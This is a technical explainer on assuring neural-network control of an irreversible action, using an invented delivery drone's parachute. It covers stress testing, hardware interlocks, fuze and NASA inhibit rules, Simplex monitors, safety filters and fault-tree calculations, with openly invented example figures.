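Adaptive stress testing is a form of falsification that searches for the most likely way to fail. A search program, often one that learns by trial and error, chooses the disturbance at each step of a simulated flight. It gains points when the parachute fires and loses points for improbable disturbances. The search produces a sequence of plausible errors, but the number of failures it finds does not indicate how often failures occur.

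The noise model determines what counts as plausible. If the team models accelerometer errors as independent Gaussian noise, the search will avoid ten large errors in the same direction because the model assigns them a very low probability, although a single message from the data mast can produce them. The team should have the program choose whole messages, so that it counts the rarity of a message once instead of ten times.

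### What to repeat after a change

Retraining leaves the wiring alone and changes everything that depends on the score. For the invented drone, the division looks like this:

| Change | Repeat | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Proofs, closed-loop analysis, rounding check, injected noise, tests for missed actuation | Current in the initiator leads, measured sensor errors |
| New compiler or precision | Rounding check, injected noise | Proofs, if they allow for the new rounding error |
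| New processor | Rounding check, injected noise, radio tests of the board and driver | Proofs, on the same condition |
| New accelerometer batch | Sensor error in the radio field | Proofs, if the error still fits the disturbance set |
| New cable route | Radio tests of the leads and sensors | Proofs, on the same condition |

The team should compare the old and new networks input by input, because two networks with the same average performance can fail on different inputs. Wan and Wang note that researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The drone's team can keep every near miss from earlier campaigns and replay it on each release. Passing those replays is necessary, but it adds nothing to the zero-failure bound, particularly if the engineers added the same cases to the training data.

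Retrying also weakens the bound. A network with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If the team keeps retraining and testing networks with this failure rate, there is a 51% chance that at least one of the first 14 passes. The report on the successful release therefore has to include the failed attempts, and the team should require more trials after each one.

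Hardware also changes without anyone deciding to change it. The Department of Defense reports that on one type of Navy fighter, 10 to 15% of the electrical bonds measured on a new aircraft were out of specification, compared with 70 to 80% on ten-year-old aircraft. These bonds connect shields and equipment cases to the airframe, so the shielding gets worse as they fail. On a Navy attack aircraft, maintenance crews wire-brushed a powdery residue off new corrosion-resistant connectors and removed the conductive coating with it.

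The Department recommends considering requalification once enough small modifications have accumulated, even if each was harmless alone. For the drone, this means periodically taking a few of the oldest machines out of service and repeating the radio tests on them, whether or not the network has changed.

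## Interlocks between the controller and the actuator

The proofs and tests make it less likely that noise will make the network command the parachute. But if a wrong command leaves the drone's processor, the driver carries it out. An interlock blocks the action unless a further condition holds, and something other than the controller has to check that condition.

### Assuming that the software fails

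A fuze is the device that sets off a munition. According to U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), the Army's fuze safety board advises assigning a failure probability of around 100% to a fuze's software and microprocessor logic. The safety claim then depends on independent hardware that would also have to fail before the munition went off.

In a fault tree, software failure and hardware failure are inputs to an AND gate, which multiplies their probabilities. If the software's probability of failure is 1 and the hardware's is p, the combined probability is p. If p is low enough to meet the requirement by itself, the engineers can delete everything below the software's branch. The Armaments Center calls this pruning and gives software-controlled triggers as a perfect example.

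The rule suits a neural network because nobody knows how often noise will make the network fail. Suppose a hardware barrier on the invented drone would wrongly let the driver's current through on one flight in 100,000. The driver then causes a false actuation on at most one flight in 100,000, even if the network sends a false command on every flight. This bound doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining.

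The drawback is that good work on the network does not improve the calculated result, so a team with a complete proof needs the same hardware as a team with none. The assumption also helps only against false actuation. If the team assumed that the network failed in every real fall too, the parachute would never open, and no barrier could change that. The team therefore still needs evidence that the network recognises real falls.

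Running the network on a safety-certified chip doesn't remove the need for the rule, because the network can still produce a wrong g even when the chip works correctly. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) describe a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor, running on a chip that meets the car industry's strictest safety level. They point out that the safety standard covers the chip and its supporting software, but not failures of the network itself, such as those caused by inadequate training data.

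### Plausibility checks

Software guards weigh nothing and can stop many errors before they reach the hardware. Under NASA's *SWE-134*, safety-critical software must, among other things, start in a known safe state, detect accidental changes to its memory, and reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order. For example, the drone's software could reject any command to fire that arrives before take-off.

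A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible. If the drone's accelerometer indicates free fall, the barometer should soon show a loss of height. In the first 0.3 seconds the drone falls less than half a metre, which the team could not distinguish from barometer noise of that size (another invented figure). After 0.5 seconds it has fallen 1.2 m, enough for the check to be useful, but waiting for the check delays the parachute by half a second.

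One radio message could defeat this check by making the accelerometer indicate a fall and the barometer indicate a loss of height. Checks for impossible values would not catch an accelerometer that reads 0.8 m/s² too low in a hover, because that reading is still possible. This error could be enough to bring g to 0 in a hard turn.

### Detecting injected signals

*Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (Zhang, 2022) describes a detector for interference on the wires that lead to an actuator. The sender puts the same signal on the actuator's wire and on a reference wire, and an amplifier measures the difference, which is close to zero when there is no interference.

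The two wires must pick up interference differently, for example because they differ in length or only the reference has extra shielding. If the reference picks up 1/K as much interference as the main wire, the amplifier receives the difference, which is (K − 1)/K of the interference on the main wire. This is 90% when K = 10 and about 9% when K = 1.1. With identical wires, the amplifier receives none of the interference, however strong it is.

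Zhang built the detector into a loudspeaker system and a motor controller. An initiator is harder to protect, because the detector only alerts a microcontroller, which must then respond. A 5 A current ignites the drone's charge in under a millisecond, so an alarm from a detector on the firing leads could come too late. The detector would be more useful on the command line, if the driver waited a few milliseconds for an all-clear before connecting the battery.

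To detect interference in cameras, Zhang and colleagues use pixels that the manufacturer has permanently covered. These pixels should always read dark, so a bright value indicates interference. In laboratory tests with an antenna 5 to 20 cm from the camera, the best equal error rate was 0.027, meaning that the detector missed 2.7% of the disturbed images and raised a false alarm on 2.7% of the clean ones. At 30 images a second, this would mean a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds. A less sensitive setting would raise fewer false alarms but miss more interference.

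The drone's team could copy the idea by connecting a fixed resistor to a spare amplifier and converter, through the same type of cable as the accelerometer. Any change in that channel's reading would indicate interference. However, the resistor would not respond to vibration, which most likely set off the drone's parachute.

The team also has to decide what an alarm should do. If it blocks the parachute during a 100-millisecond message, a drone that starts falling as the message begins drops only 5 cm before the block ends. But a transmitter that sent continuously would block the parachute for as long as the drone was in range.

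### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simple one that engineers can analyse. A monitor watches the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Engineers developed the architecture in the 1990s to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

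In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) apply the architecture to neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition. They tested it on a rotating pendulum and a small rover. In both cases, switching from the network to a simple controller prevented failures the network would have caused.

Suppose the invented drone has a simple height controller that can recover from any descent slower than 4 m/s. The monitor might switch to it at an estimated 3 m/s, because the estimate can be off by 0.4 m/s and the drone may speed up further during the switch. If a faulty sensor makes the estimate 2 m/s too low, the monitor won't switch until the drone is actually sinking at 5 m/s, which is too fast for the simple controller to recover.

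Nesti and colleagues put sensing and monitoring in a protected compartment, separate from the network's, so a crash in the network's software cannot corrupt the readings. This doesn't help if the sensor itself gives a wrong reading. Both compartments also run on one chip and are kept apart by software, so a disturbance of the chip's power supply could affect the network and the monitor together.

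Simplex has a more basic limitation for irreversible actions, because it lets the untrusted controller act until the monitor intervenes. This works for steering, where the simple controller can correct a bad turn, but that controller can't undo a parachute deployment. The system therefore has to check the command to fire the parachute before carrying it out.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each command before it takes effect. It changes the command only if the machine would otherwise leave a set of states that engineers have proved safe. One common type uses a function h that is positive in safe states, and limits how quickly h can fall.

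For the drone's descent, let h = 4 − s, where s is the sink speed in m/s. Suppose the filter lets h lose at most half of its value every half second. The sink speed half a second later can then be at most 2 + 0.5 × s. If the drone is sinking at 3 m/s, the limit is 3.5 m/s, so the filter reduces a command to sink 1 m/s faster to 0.5 m/s faster. The speed can approach 4 m/s but never exceed it.

Suppose the drone is sinking at 3 m/s but the filter receives an estimate of 1 m/s. The filter calculates a limit of 2.5 m/s and allows an increase of up to 1.5 m/s. The true speed can then reach 4.5 m/s, even though the filter has worked as designed. The team can guard against an error of known size by having the filter use the fastest descent consistent with the estimate, but an error outside the disturbance set can still let the drone exceed the limit.

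A command to fire a parachute has no weaker version, so the filter can only pass it on or block it, which makes the filter a software interlock.

### Whether safety filters count towards functional safety

Functional safety standards require engineers to show that they have reduced risk to an acceptable level. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) examine whether a filter can contribute to this. They found that earlier surveys covered the mathematics of filters but not their place in the standards. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI and functional safety, recommends supervising AI systems to keep them within safe limits but doesn't assess particular types of filter.

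Hess and colleagues conclude that filters can provably reduce risk. They express risk as the product of four factors: how often hazardous behaviour occurs, how likely it is to cause a critical event, how likely the system is to lose control of that event, and how likely severe harm is to result. They emphasise the third factor, which is where a filter on the drone would help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network sends one false command every 100 flight hours, half of these commands come at a dangerous moment, and a tenth of the resulting accidents cause severe harm. Without a filter, the rate of severe harm is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 cases per 10,000 flight hours. A filter that misses one false command in 1,000 reduces this to 5 cases per 10 million flight hours. But if the interference that causes a false command also makes the filter miss it half of the time, the filter only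 halves the risk.

The argument is convincing in principle, but it relates concepts and does not certify a product. A team that wants credit for a filter has to show that the filter's inputs stay accurate when the network's inputs do not. That usually requires a separate sensor, and the team might then be better off with a separate circuit too.

### Keeping the power path open

Hardware can block the energy needed for the action, whatever the software has calculated. NASA's *Including Key Design Features in Safety-Critical Pyrotechnic Firing Circuits* (2023) recommends three switches in series. The arm switch is closest to the power source and stays open until firing is imminent. The other two are firing switches, one before the initiator and one after it, on the return wire. If damaged insulation lets a live wire touch the initiator's supply lead, the open switch on the return wire still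 blocks the current.

NASA criticises some recent programmes for flying without an arm switch. Some of these programmes put the switch in ground equipment, while others kept power connected up to the final firing switches and relied on software for arming.

If the drone's processor controlled all three switches, one wrong value of g would close them all. NASA therefore recommends putting the arming system in a separate fault containment region. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) defines such a region as a collection of components that a single fault can affect because they share hardware.

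*The DoD Fuze Engineering Standardization Working Group's (FESWG) Technical Manual* (Hughes, 2007) also restricts the logic that operates such switches. Each safety feature must use the simplest practical logic device, and that device must not be reprogrammable after manufacture. If every safety feature uses logic, at least two must use dissimilar types. The logic should receive power as late as practical, because an electronic arming device is safe without power. A network that the team retrains every month breaks the rule on reprogramming, so it should have no part in the interlock.

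Open switches don't protect against current that a radio field induces in the leads between the last switch and the initiator, so the drone still needs its 16.5 dB margin there.

### Signals that noise is unlikely to imitate

An ordinary switch closes when it receives a steady voltage, which a stuck output or a rectified radio signal can also produce. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes a stricter arrangement for fuzes without a mechanical barrier, in which at least two safety features must control at least three breaks in the energy path. At least one break must be dynamic, meaning it passes energy only while its control signal keeps alternating. A transformer can do this because it doesn't pass a steady voltage.

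A dynamic switch could still operate if another source produced the same alternating signal. In *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*, Janow therefore rules out system clocks at frequencies that might drive the switch.

A coded enable signal is harder for noise to imitate. If the drone's driver accepts only one particular 32-bit code, random bits have a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching it. At 100 attempts a second, a match would take about 1.4 years of continuous noise on average. But the code protects only against noise on the wire, because the processor still sends the correct code if a corrupted reading brings g to 0.

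### Mechanical barriers

Many fuzes have a solid barrier between the initiator and the main charge, which stops the explosion from spreading if the initiator fires too early. Unlike the open switches, the barrier also protects against current induced directly in the initiator's leads. On the drone, a steel pin could hold the parachute container shut, but the container would have to withstand the pressure if the charge fired.

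If a fuze has no such barrier, the initiator must not fire at any voltage below 500 V. Janow, who chaired the Army's board, believes 500 V was simply the lowest figure everyone in the room could agree on.

The board also rejects a second safety feature that is only "a lock on a lock". For example, if a padlock secures a door bolt, breaking the bolt opens the door with the padlock still closed. A height circuit on the drone would have the same weakness if it only kept another switch from moving, so the circuit needs its own break in the power path.

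### Two different physical conditions

Early First World War fuzes mostly relied on one safety mechanism. Second World War fuzes had to sense two independent conditions before arming. An artillery fuze, for example, can require both the acceleration of firing and the spin from the barrel. A fall from a lorry might produce a similar acceleration without the spin.

The standard's older revision E requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, enabled by signals from different environments, according to a copy on Integrated Publishing. Designers should avoid using signals from conditions that the fuze might meet before launch. Where software directly controls a safety feature, the revision also requires detailed analysis and testing of that software.

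Janow explains that velocity and acceleration do not count as different environments. Velocity is acceleration added up over time, so one false acceleration can produce both. The board also prefers conditions outside the munition to events inside it, such as a signal that its guidance is working well. Designers who have to use such an event should accept it only within a set time window.

### Counting inhibits by severity

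NASA calls each break in the energy path an inhibit. Accidentally activating a function with n independent inhibits takes n faults, so the function can tolerate n − 1. NASA has long required two independent inhibits where unintended operation would be a critical hazard, and three where it would be catastrophic. *Commercial Human-Rated System Certification* (2018), from the space safety association IAASS, also sets separate rules for critical and catastrophic hazards.

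NASA distinguishes must-work functions from must-not-work functions. Firing the drone's parachute is a must-work function in a real fall and a must-not-work function at all other times. Adding a second complete firing circuit makes the parachute more likely to open in a fall, but it also makes accidental firing more likely, because either circuit can fire the parachute by accident.

NASA (2023) describes this conflict in systems that destroy a rocket that has gone off course. The designers of these systems concentrated on making sure that the charges would fire. One switch that protected the ground crew was part of the ground equipment, so it gave no protection after launch. This was acceptable for uncrewed rockets, but on a crewed rocket, an accidental firing could destroy the vehicle before the crew escaped. NASA therefore wants enough inhibits inside each firing unit to tolerate two faults.

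Inhibits also need monitoring. If a switch sticks closed and nobody notices, a circuit with three inhibits has only two that work. NASA traditionally requires engineers to monitor a switch's state before counting it as a safety-critical inhibit.

Hodson and colleagues warn that designers sometimes analyse only the loss of a function and overlook unintended activation. NASA's software guidance covers programs that do the wrong thing as well as programs that stop. Hodson and colleagues add that designers should not count the effects of the space environment as one of the tolerated faults, so a spacecraft that has already lost a component still has to withstand radiation. By the same reasoning, the drone has to withstand a message from the data mast even when one of its switches has already stuck.

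### Two interlocks for the drone

The invented drone needs interlock conditions that hold in a real fall but rarely otherwise. Its first interlock is a free-fall switch with a small weight on a spring. In a hover, the weight compresses the spring and keeps an electrical contact open. If the load along the drone's vertical axis drops below 3 m/s², the spring pushes the weight up and closes the contact. The contact is in the supply line to the driver and can carry the 5 A firing current.

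The second interlock is a minimum-height circuit with its own battery. It measures the distance to the ground with a downward-pointing laser and closes a relay on the initiator's return wire only if it has measured at least 20 m within the last second. The one-second window lets the relay stay closed briefly if the drone starts to tumble and the laser no longer points at the ground. If the circuit loses power, the relay opens.

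The team then checks what each interlock shares with the network and with the other interlock:

| Test | Free-fall switch | Minimum-height circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Own weight and spring | Own laser, while the network uses a barometer |
| Power | Needs none to detect a fall | Own battery |
| Wiring | Supply line, with no connection to the processor | Return wire, with a separate cable and connector |
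| Physical cause | Vibration can affect both the switch and the accelerometer | Tilting can affect both the laser and the free-fall switch |

The first three rows look good, but the last one shows a serious fault. If the drone lies on its side in a warehouse, gravity puts no load along its vertical axis, so the free-fall switch closes. The laser now points across the room and might measure 20 m to the far wall, which would close the relay. Tipping the drone over can therefore defeat both interlocks, even though they share no parts.

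The team can replace the switch with one in which weak springs hold the weight at the centre of a small chamber. Gravity then pulls the weight off centre whichever way the drone is lying, and the contact closes only when there is almost no load in any direction.

Vibration might still shake the weight onto the contact and corrupt the accelerometer's readings at the same time. Oil in the chamber would damp fast shaking, but the team still has to test the switch on a vibration table. A strong radio field could also disturb the electronics that control the height relay, so the radio tests have to include that circuit.

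The network can also create the condition that the free-fall switch is supposed to check, because its command stops the motors as well as firing the parachute. If noise brings g to 0 at 60 m, the motors stop, the drone really starts to fall, the switch closes, and the parachute fires, so the interlock only delays the false actuation.

The team therefore has to block the motor-stop command too. The motor-stop relay can draw its power through the free-fall switch, so that a false command in level flight affects neither the motors nor the parachute. The height network could still cause a fall by cutting the throttle, so a separate limit has to keep it from reducing thrust that far.

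With these corrections, the number of interlocks that would still block a false command depends on the situation:

| Situation | Free-fall switch | Height relay | Interlocks blocking the parachute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in a crate, height circuit off | Open | Open | 2 |
| Falling off a workbench | Closed | Open | 1 |
| Hovering at 5 m | Open | Open | 2 |
| Cruising at 60 m | Open | Closed | 1 |
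| Falling from 60 m | Closed | Closed | 0, as intended |
| Falling from 10 m | Closed | Open | 1, because the drone is too low |

The drone spends most of its flight in cruise, where only the free-fall switch can stop a false command from deploying the parachute. NASA requires three inhibits for a catastrophic hazard, so the design does not meet that requirement, even though a drawing of it shows two interlocks and a driver. A second free-fall switch in series would protect against one contact sticking closed, but the same vibration could close both switches.

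The team should also test each interlock with the other one disabled, which Janow calls subverted safety testing. In one case, the Army's board accepted a fuze part that did not meet the board's usual preferences, partly because the part had passed rough-handling tests with another lock missing. To test the height relay, technicians could hold the free-fall contact closed, place the drone below 20 m, and send the command to fire. If the relay works independently, no current will reach the inert initiator.

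### When an interlock blocks a needed action

Every interlock is one more thing that has to work in an emergency. Suppose the parachute opens in 97% of attempts and each of two interlocks closes in 97% of real falls. If their failures are independent, the system works in 0.97³, or 91%, of falls. A third interlock of the same quality would reduce this to 89%, below the 90% reliability that EASA's test of 30 activations demonstrates for the parachute alone.

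Two parallel firing circuits, each with its own three interlocks, would bring the figure back up to 96%. Each circuit would keep its full protection against false actuation, but two circuits could go wrong instead of one, and the drone would have to carry both.

Duplicating the circuits doesn't help if the physical condition they detect is absent. A drone that loses half of its lift still has a load of about 4.9 m/s², so its free-fall switch stays open while it sinks. Spinning can also keep the switch open. If the switch is 5 cm from the axis and the drone spins twice a second, the weight inside it experiences 7.9 m/s² outwards. The team can reduce this by mounting the switch closer to the centre, but a broken propeller may shift the axis.

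Even after a complete loss of power, the drone has only a short time to act, because air resistance gradually restores the load on the weight as the drone speeds up. If the drone's terminal speed is 20 m/s, the load returns to 3 m/s² after about 1.3 seconds and the switch opens again. A circuit could hold the fall signal for another two seconds, but it would also hold a signal caused by a brief jolt, so the team has to keep the hold time short and make sure that the circuit resets itself.

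The best threshold therefore depends on the emergencies the drone is likely to face. A switch that closed at 6 m/s² would catch the loss of half the lift, but it would also close more often during ordinary turbulence or a quick descent. The team should choose the threshold from recordings of both real failures and rough flights, and state in which emergencies the interlock will block the action.

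### Actions without a simple physical condition

A defibrillator has no separate physical condition, such as free fall, that an interlock could check before allowing a shock. Whether a patient needs a shock depends on the heart's rhythm, which is what the learned classifier is meant to recognise. A circuit can confirm that the pads are attached, but they would also be attached to a patient with a healthy rhythm. A second classifier that used the same pads would receive the same noise from chest compressions.

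Many defibrillators deliver a shock only when a rescuer presses a button. This adds some independent information, because the rescuer can notice that the patient is awake or that someone is touching them, but it adds little about the heart rhythm. A rescuer who always presses the button when the machine advises a shock is a weak barrier.

Designers can also make as many steps of the action reversible as possible. A defibrillator stores energy in a capacitor before the shock and can discharge it internally if the heart rhythm changes. The classifier can therefore make a mistake during charging without harming the patient, and only the final release needs the strictest protection.

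A separate timer could block a rocket engine's shutdown command except between 140 and 160 seconds after launch (again invented figures). Noise at 60 seconds would then have no effect, but noise at 150 seconds could still stop the engine early. The timer would also block an emergency shutdown at 60 seconds, unless the designers gave that command another path, which would need its own interlock.

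## Combining the evidence and judging it

The drone's team now has proofs about the network, a margin on the firing circuit, test results and two interlocks. Someone has to decide whether together they justify flying over people.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. The paper describes how a system without one can pass every review. Security testers look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanics are reliable, but neither notices that a manipulated sensor input could make the robot move dangerously. On the drone, a radio laboratory could approve the initiator leads and a software team could approve the network without anyone checking that the height relay still works in a strong radio field.

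A useful claim specifies the action, the phase and a numerical limit. For the invented drone, the claim might be that the parachute fires falsely on no more than one delivery in a million while the drone is armed on its launch pad.

### The drone's fault tree

The team can test this claim by adding probabilities to the fault tree from its inventory:

- The parachute fires falsely on the pad (OR)
  - Battery current reaches the initiator (AND)
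    - The driver connects the battery: 1
    - The free-fall switch fails to block the current: 0.001
    - The height relay fails to block the current: 0.001
  - A radio field induces enough current in the leads: 2 × 10^-7

The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, so its probability is the product of theirs if they are independent. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input does. For two independent inputs with probabilities A and B, the probability of that output is A + B − A × B, because adding A and B double-counts the cases in which both occur.

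The U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center illustrates this with coins. The chance of at least one head in two tosses is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25, or 75%. Just adding the probabilities gives 100% for two tosses and an impossible 150% for three. The correct formula is for an ordinary OR, although the Center's slides call it an "exclusive or". An exclusive or would leave out the case of two heads and give 50%.

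Adding the input probabilities is accurate enough when they are all small, but one input in the drone's tree has probability 1. If the network sends a false command with probability 1 and interference operates the driver with probability 0.01, addition gives 1.01 instead of the 1 given by the exact formula.

The team can therefore use a single value of 1 for everything that might make the driver connect the battery. This covers four of the five paths in the inventory: the accelerometer, the barometer, the processor and the command line. The fifth path, current induced in the initiator leads, bypasses the driver and both interlocks, so it needs a separate branch.

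Suppose the rewired firing circuit just meets its 16.5 dB margin, so that it carries 0.15 A at 200 V/m and would reach 1 A at about 1,340 V/m. Suppose also that the drone meets a field above 200 V/m on one delivery in 10,000, and above 1,340 V/m on one in 10 million. At most 0.1% of initiators fire at currents up to 1 A, and the team assumes that all of them fire above that. The branch's probability per delivery is then 0.0001 × 0.001 + 0.0000001 × 1, or 2 × 10^-7.

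For all other deliveries, the team treats firing as impossible. Extending the supplier's bell curve down to 0.15 A would instead give a probability of about 10^-77. According to the Armaments Center, an analysis that depends on probabilities below 10^-12 overlooks more important risks. A damaged bridgewire in one initiator in a million would matter far more than the probability calculated from the curve.

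### The controller branch

In this example, each interlock fails to block the current on one delivery in 1,000, a failure rate a hundred times higher than that of the single barrier used earlier to explain pruning. With the network's failure probability set to 1, the controller branch on the pad has a probability of 1 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 10^-6. Adding the radio branch raises the total to 1.2 × 10^-6, so the drone narrowly misses its safety target even if the interlocks are fully independent.

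The calculation changes with the situation, because each interlock is sometimes closed by design:

| Situation | Driver connects battery | Free-fall switch lets current through | Height relay lets current through | Controller branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed on the launch pad | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10^-6 |
| Cruising at 60 m | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 10^-3 |
| Knocked off a workbench while armed | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 10^-3 |

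Multiplying both interlock probabilities for the whole flight would give a result that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 in cruise. At 1,000 deliveries a day, a probability of 10^-3 means a rate of at most one false deployment a day, which the fleet would reach only if the network sent a false command on every flight.

Stopping the motors needs its own tree because the free-fall switch is the only interlock on the motor-stop relay. If that switch fails, a false command could stop the motors, even in a hover at 5 m.

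### When interlocks fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two interlocks assumes that the interlocks fail independently. That assumption is wrong if a common cause can defeat both, such as vibration that shakes the free-fall switch closed and also disturbs the height circuit.

If 5% of each interlock's failures (another invented figure) come from causes that defeat both, the probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 × 10^-5. The remaining 95% of failures are independent and coincide with probability (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 9 × 10^-7. The total is about 5.1 × 10^-5, some fifty times the original 10^-6, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes.

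Some obvious improvements hardly help:

| Design | Independent failures coincide | Shared failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two interlocks, 5% shared | 9 × 10^-7 | 5 × 10^-5 | 5.1 × 10^-5 |
| Third interlock, defeated by the same causes | 9 × 10^-10 | 5 × 10^-5 | 5.0 × 10^-5 |
| Two interlocks, each ten times as reliable | 9 × 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-6 | 5.0 × 10^-6 |
| Two interlocks, 0.5% shared | 1 × 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-6 | 6.0 × 10^-6 |
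| Both of the last two changes | 1 × 10^-8 | 5 × 10^-7 | 5.1 × 10^-7 |

Only the last design gets below one in a million, and the team could not demonstrate from experience that no more than 0.5% of its interlock failures are shared. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about 600 recorded interlock failures, none of them shared. If each of the two interlocks fails once in 10,000 deliveries, collecting 600 failures would take about three million deliveries, or eight years at 1,000 a day.

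The team therefore has to argue from the design that the share is low. Separate sensors, power supplies and wiring each remove some shared causes. The team can test for the others, for example by shaking the whole drone on a vibration table while recording both interlocks. The next edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, adds requirements on common-cause failures, according to IEC.

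### How the result compares with fuze limits

The limits in MIL-STD-1316, the US military's fuze safety standard, are a useful comparison for a delivery drone, although no fuze standard applies to one. The Armaments Center lists these limits for launched munitions. Arming means the fuze becomes ready to fire, and functioning means it fires. Safe separation is the point at which the munition is too far away to harm the people who launched it.

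| Phase | Limit for accidental arming | Limit for accidental functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The drone on its pad corresponds roughly to a munition before launch. Its controller branch just meets the limit of one in a million if the interlocks fail independently, but exceeds it by a factor of about fifty if 5% of their failures are shared.

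Comparing the drone's 10^-3 in cruise with the equal arming limit before safe separation would be misleading, because the drone's figure is for a parachute that has already fired and the arming limit is for a fuze that is only ready to fire. The arming limits also relax as a munition moves away from its crew, but the drone may have people below it for the whole flight.

### Which evidence can lower a number

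Trials of an interlock can directly justify a lower failure probability for it. If the free-fall switch blocks the current in 2,995 independent, representative trials without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 0.001. The same result for the height relay supports the same claim. Testing the pair directly to one in a million would take about three million trials. The fault tree calculation needs only about 6,000 because it relies on the assumption that the two interlocks fail independently, which deserves at least as much scrutiny as the trials.

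Other evidence only supports an assumption:

| Evidence | Its role in the tree |
|---|---|
| Interlock trials | Lower the interlocks' failure probabilities |
| Initiator firing tests | Limit the chance of firing at up to 1 A to 0.1% |
| Survey of radio fields | Lowers the probability of a strong field, if it covers the places where the drone goes |
| Radio margin test | Supports treating ordinary fields as harmless |
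| Separate sensors, power and wiring | Support multiplying the interlock probabilities |
| Tests of different configurations | Support using one tree for the whole fleet |
| Proof about the network | Changes nothing while the network counts as 1 |

If better shielding raised the radio margin from 16.5 to 20 dB, the assumption about ordinary fields would become safer, but the team could not convert the extra 3.5 dB into a probability without knowing how often fields of each strength occur.

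For component failures, the Armaments Center accepts conservative engineering judgment as well as published reliability data. It also wants analysts to use the tree to judge how robust the design is, giving less weight to inspection and production history.

### Whether a proof should earn credit

The drone's 10^-3 in cruise shows the cost of always counting the network as 1, whatever the team has proved about it.

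There is a good case for giving the proof some credit. Hess and colleagues note that IEC 61508 explicitly recommends formal methods, which include mathematical proof, particularly for functions that need high integrity. It would be odd to recommend a proof and then ignore it in the risk calculation. They also explain that engineers can either exclude disturbances that exceed the specification, as lying outside the intended operating conditions, or show that they are rare enough. The second approach gives the team a number to use. If errors outside the disturbance set occur on one delivery in 1,000, and the team assumes each one causes a false command, the network's probability of a false command falls from 1 to 0.001. In cruise, the controller branch falls from 10^-3 to 10^-6.

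But this holds only if the proof applies to the drone that flies. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it doesn't, because of an error in the verifier, the wrong weights or a mistake in the disturbance set. The network's probability is then at least 0.01, however strong the theorem is, and the branch rises to about 1.1 × 10^-5.

Even that average is misleading, because an invalid proof is invalid for every drone that relies on it, on every flight. There is therefore a 99% chance that the fleet's limit is one false deployment in almost three years, and a 1% chance that it is one a day. It is also doubtful that the accelerometer and the free-fall switch are independent, because vibration can affect both.

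For the parachute, it is better to count the network's probability of sending a false command as 1. Another hardware barrier for cruise would add weight and could stop the parachute from deploying in a real fall, but unlike the proof, it would still be valid after the network is retrained. The proof is still worth having, because a network that rarely sends false commands rarely needs the interlocks to block one.

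The rule doesn't work without an independent barrier. Giving a defibrillator's classifier a failure probability of 1 would mean assuming that it recommends a shock for every patient with a healthy rhythm, and no device could pass. The probability has to be below 1 and come from recordings of many patients. A proof about noise would not be enough, because the classifier may also misread a clean recording.

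### The tree for missed actuations

A fault tree for accidental firing does not cover whether the device works when needed. The Armaments Center assigns that question to a separate reliability analysis, so the drone's team needs a second fault tree.

In this tree, an OR gate combines everything that could stop the parachute from opening in a real fall. The parachute and the two interlocks together work in 91% of falls. If the network recognises 99% of falls and its failures are independent of failures in the parachute and interlocks, the whole system works in 0.91 × 0.99, or about 90%, of falls. The 99% has to come from trials that represent real falls.

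Changes to the design should appear in both trees. A third interlock, for example, would lower this result to about 88%.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer can correct a pessimistic number by recalculating. Some faults void the case instead, because the evidence then describes a different drone or different conditions:

| Fault | Example on the drone | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
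| Wrong disturbance set | The mast's messages now last 200 milliseconds, but the proof covers 100 | Raw sensor recordings, the date of the route survey, and a plan for finding new transmitters |
| Untested configuration | The fleet runs 8-bit weights, but the team verified the 16-bit version | A checksum read from a drone in service, next to the checksum of the verified network |
| Shared sensor | The height circuit uses the network's barometer instead of its own laser | A drawing that traces each interlock back to its sensor and power supply |
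| Neglected missed actuations | The team raised the threshold for firing until the false alarms stopped | The second tree, with test results from realistic falls |

The shared barometer is easy to miss because the fault tree still shows two interlocks. But if one corrupted pressure reading both triggers the command and closes the height relay, the relay fails with probability 1 whenever that reading occurs. The probability for the controller branch on the pad is then 10^-3 instead of 10^-6.

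The reviewer should also ask who handled the hardware after its tests. The Armaments Center gives an example in which certified components failed because someone had marked them "pass".

### How standards treat learned functions

Reviewers have no settled rule to apply to the network. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report TR 5469, says that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, describes a gap between how developers build AI and the methods conventional standards recommend. The IET expects developers to close the gap with alternative safety arguments, but finds no consensus yet on how to handle the stages of an AI system's life.

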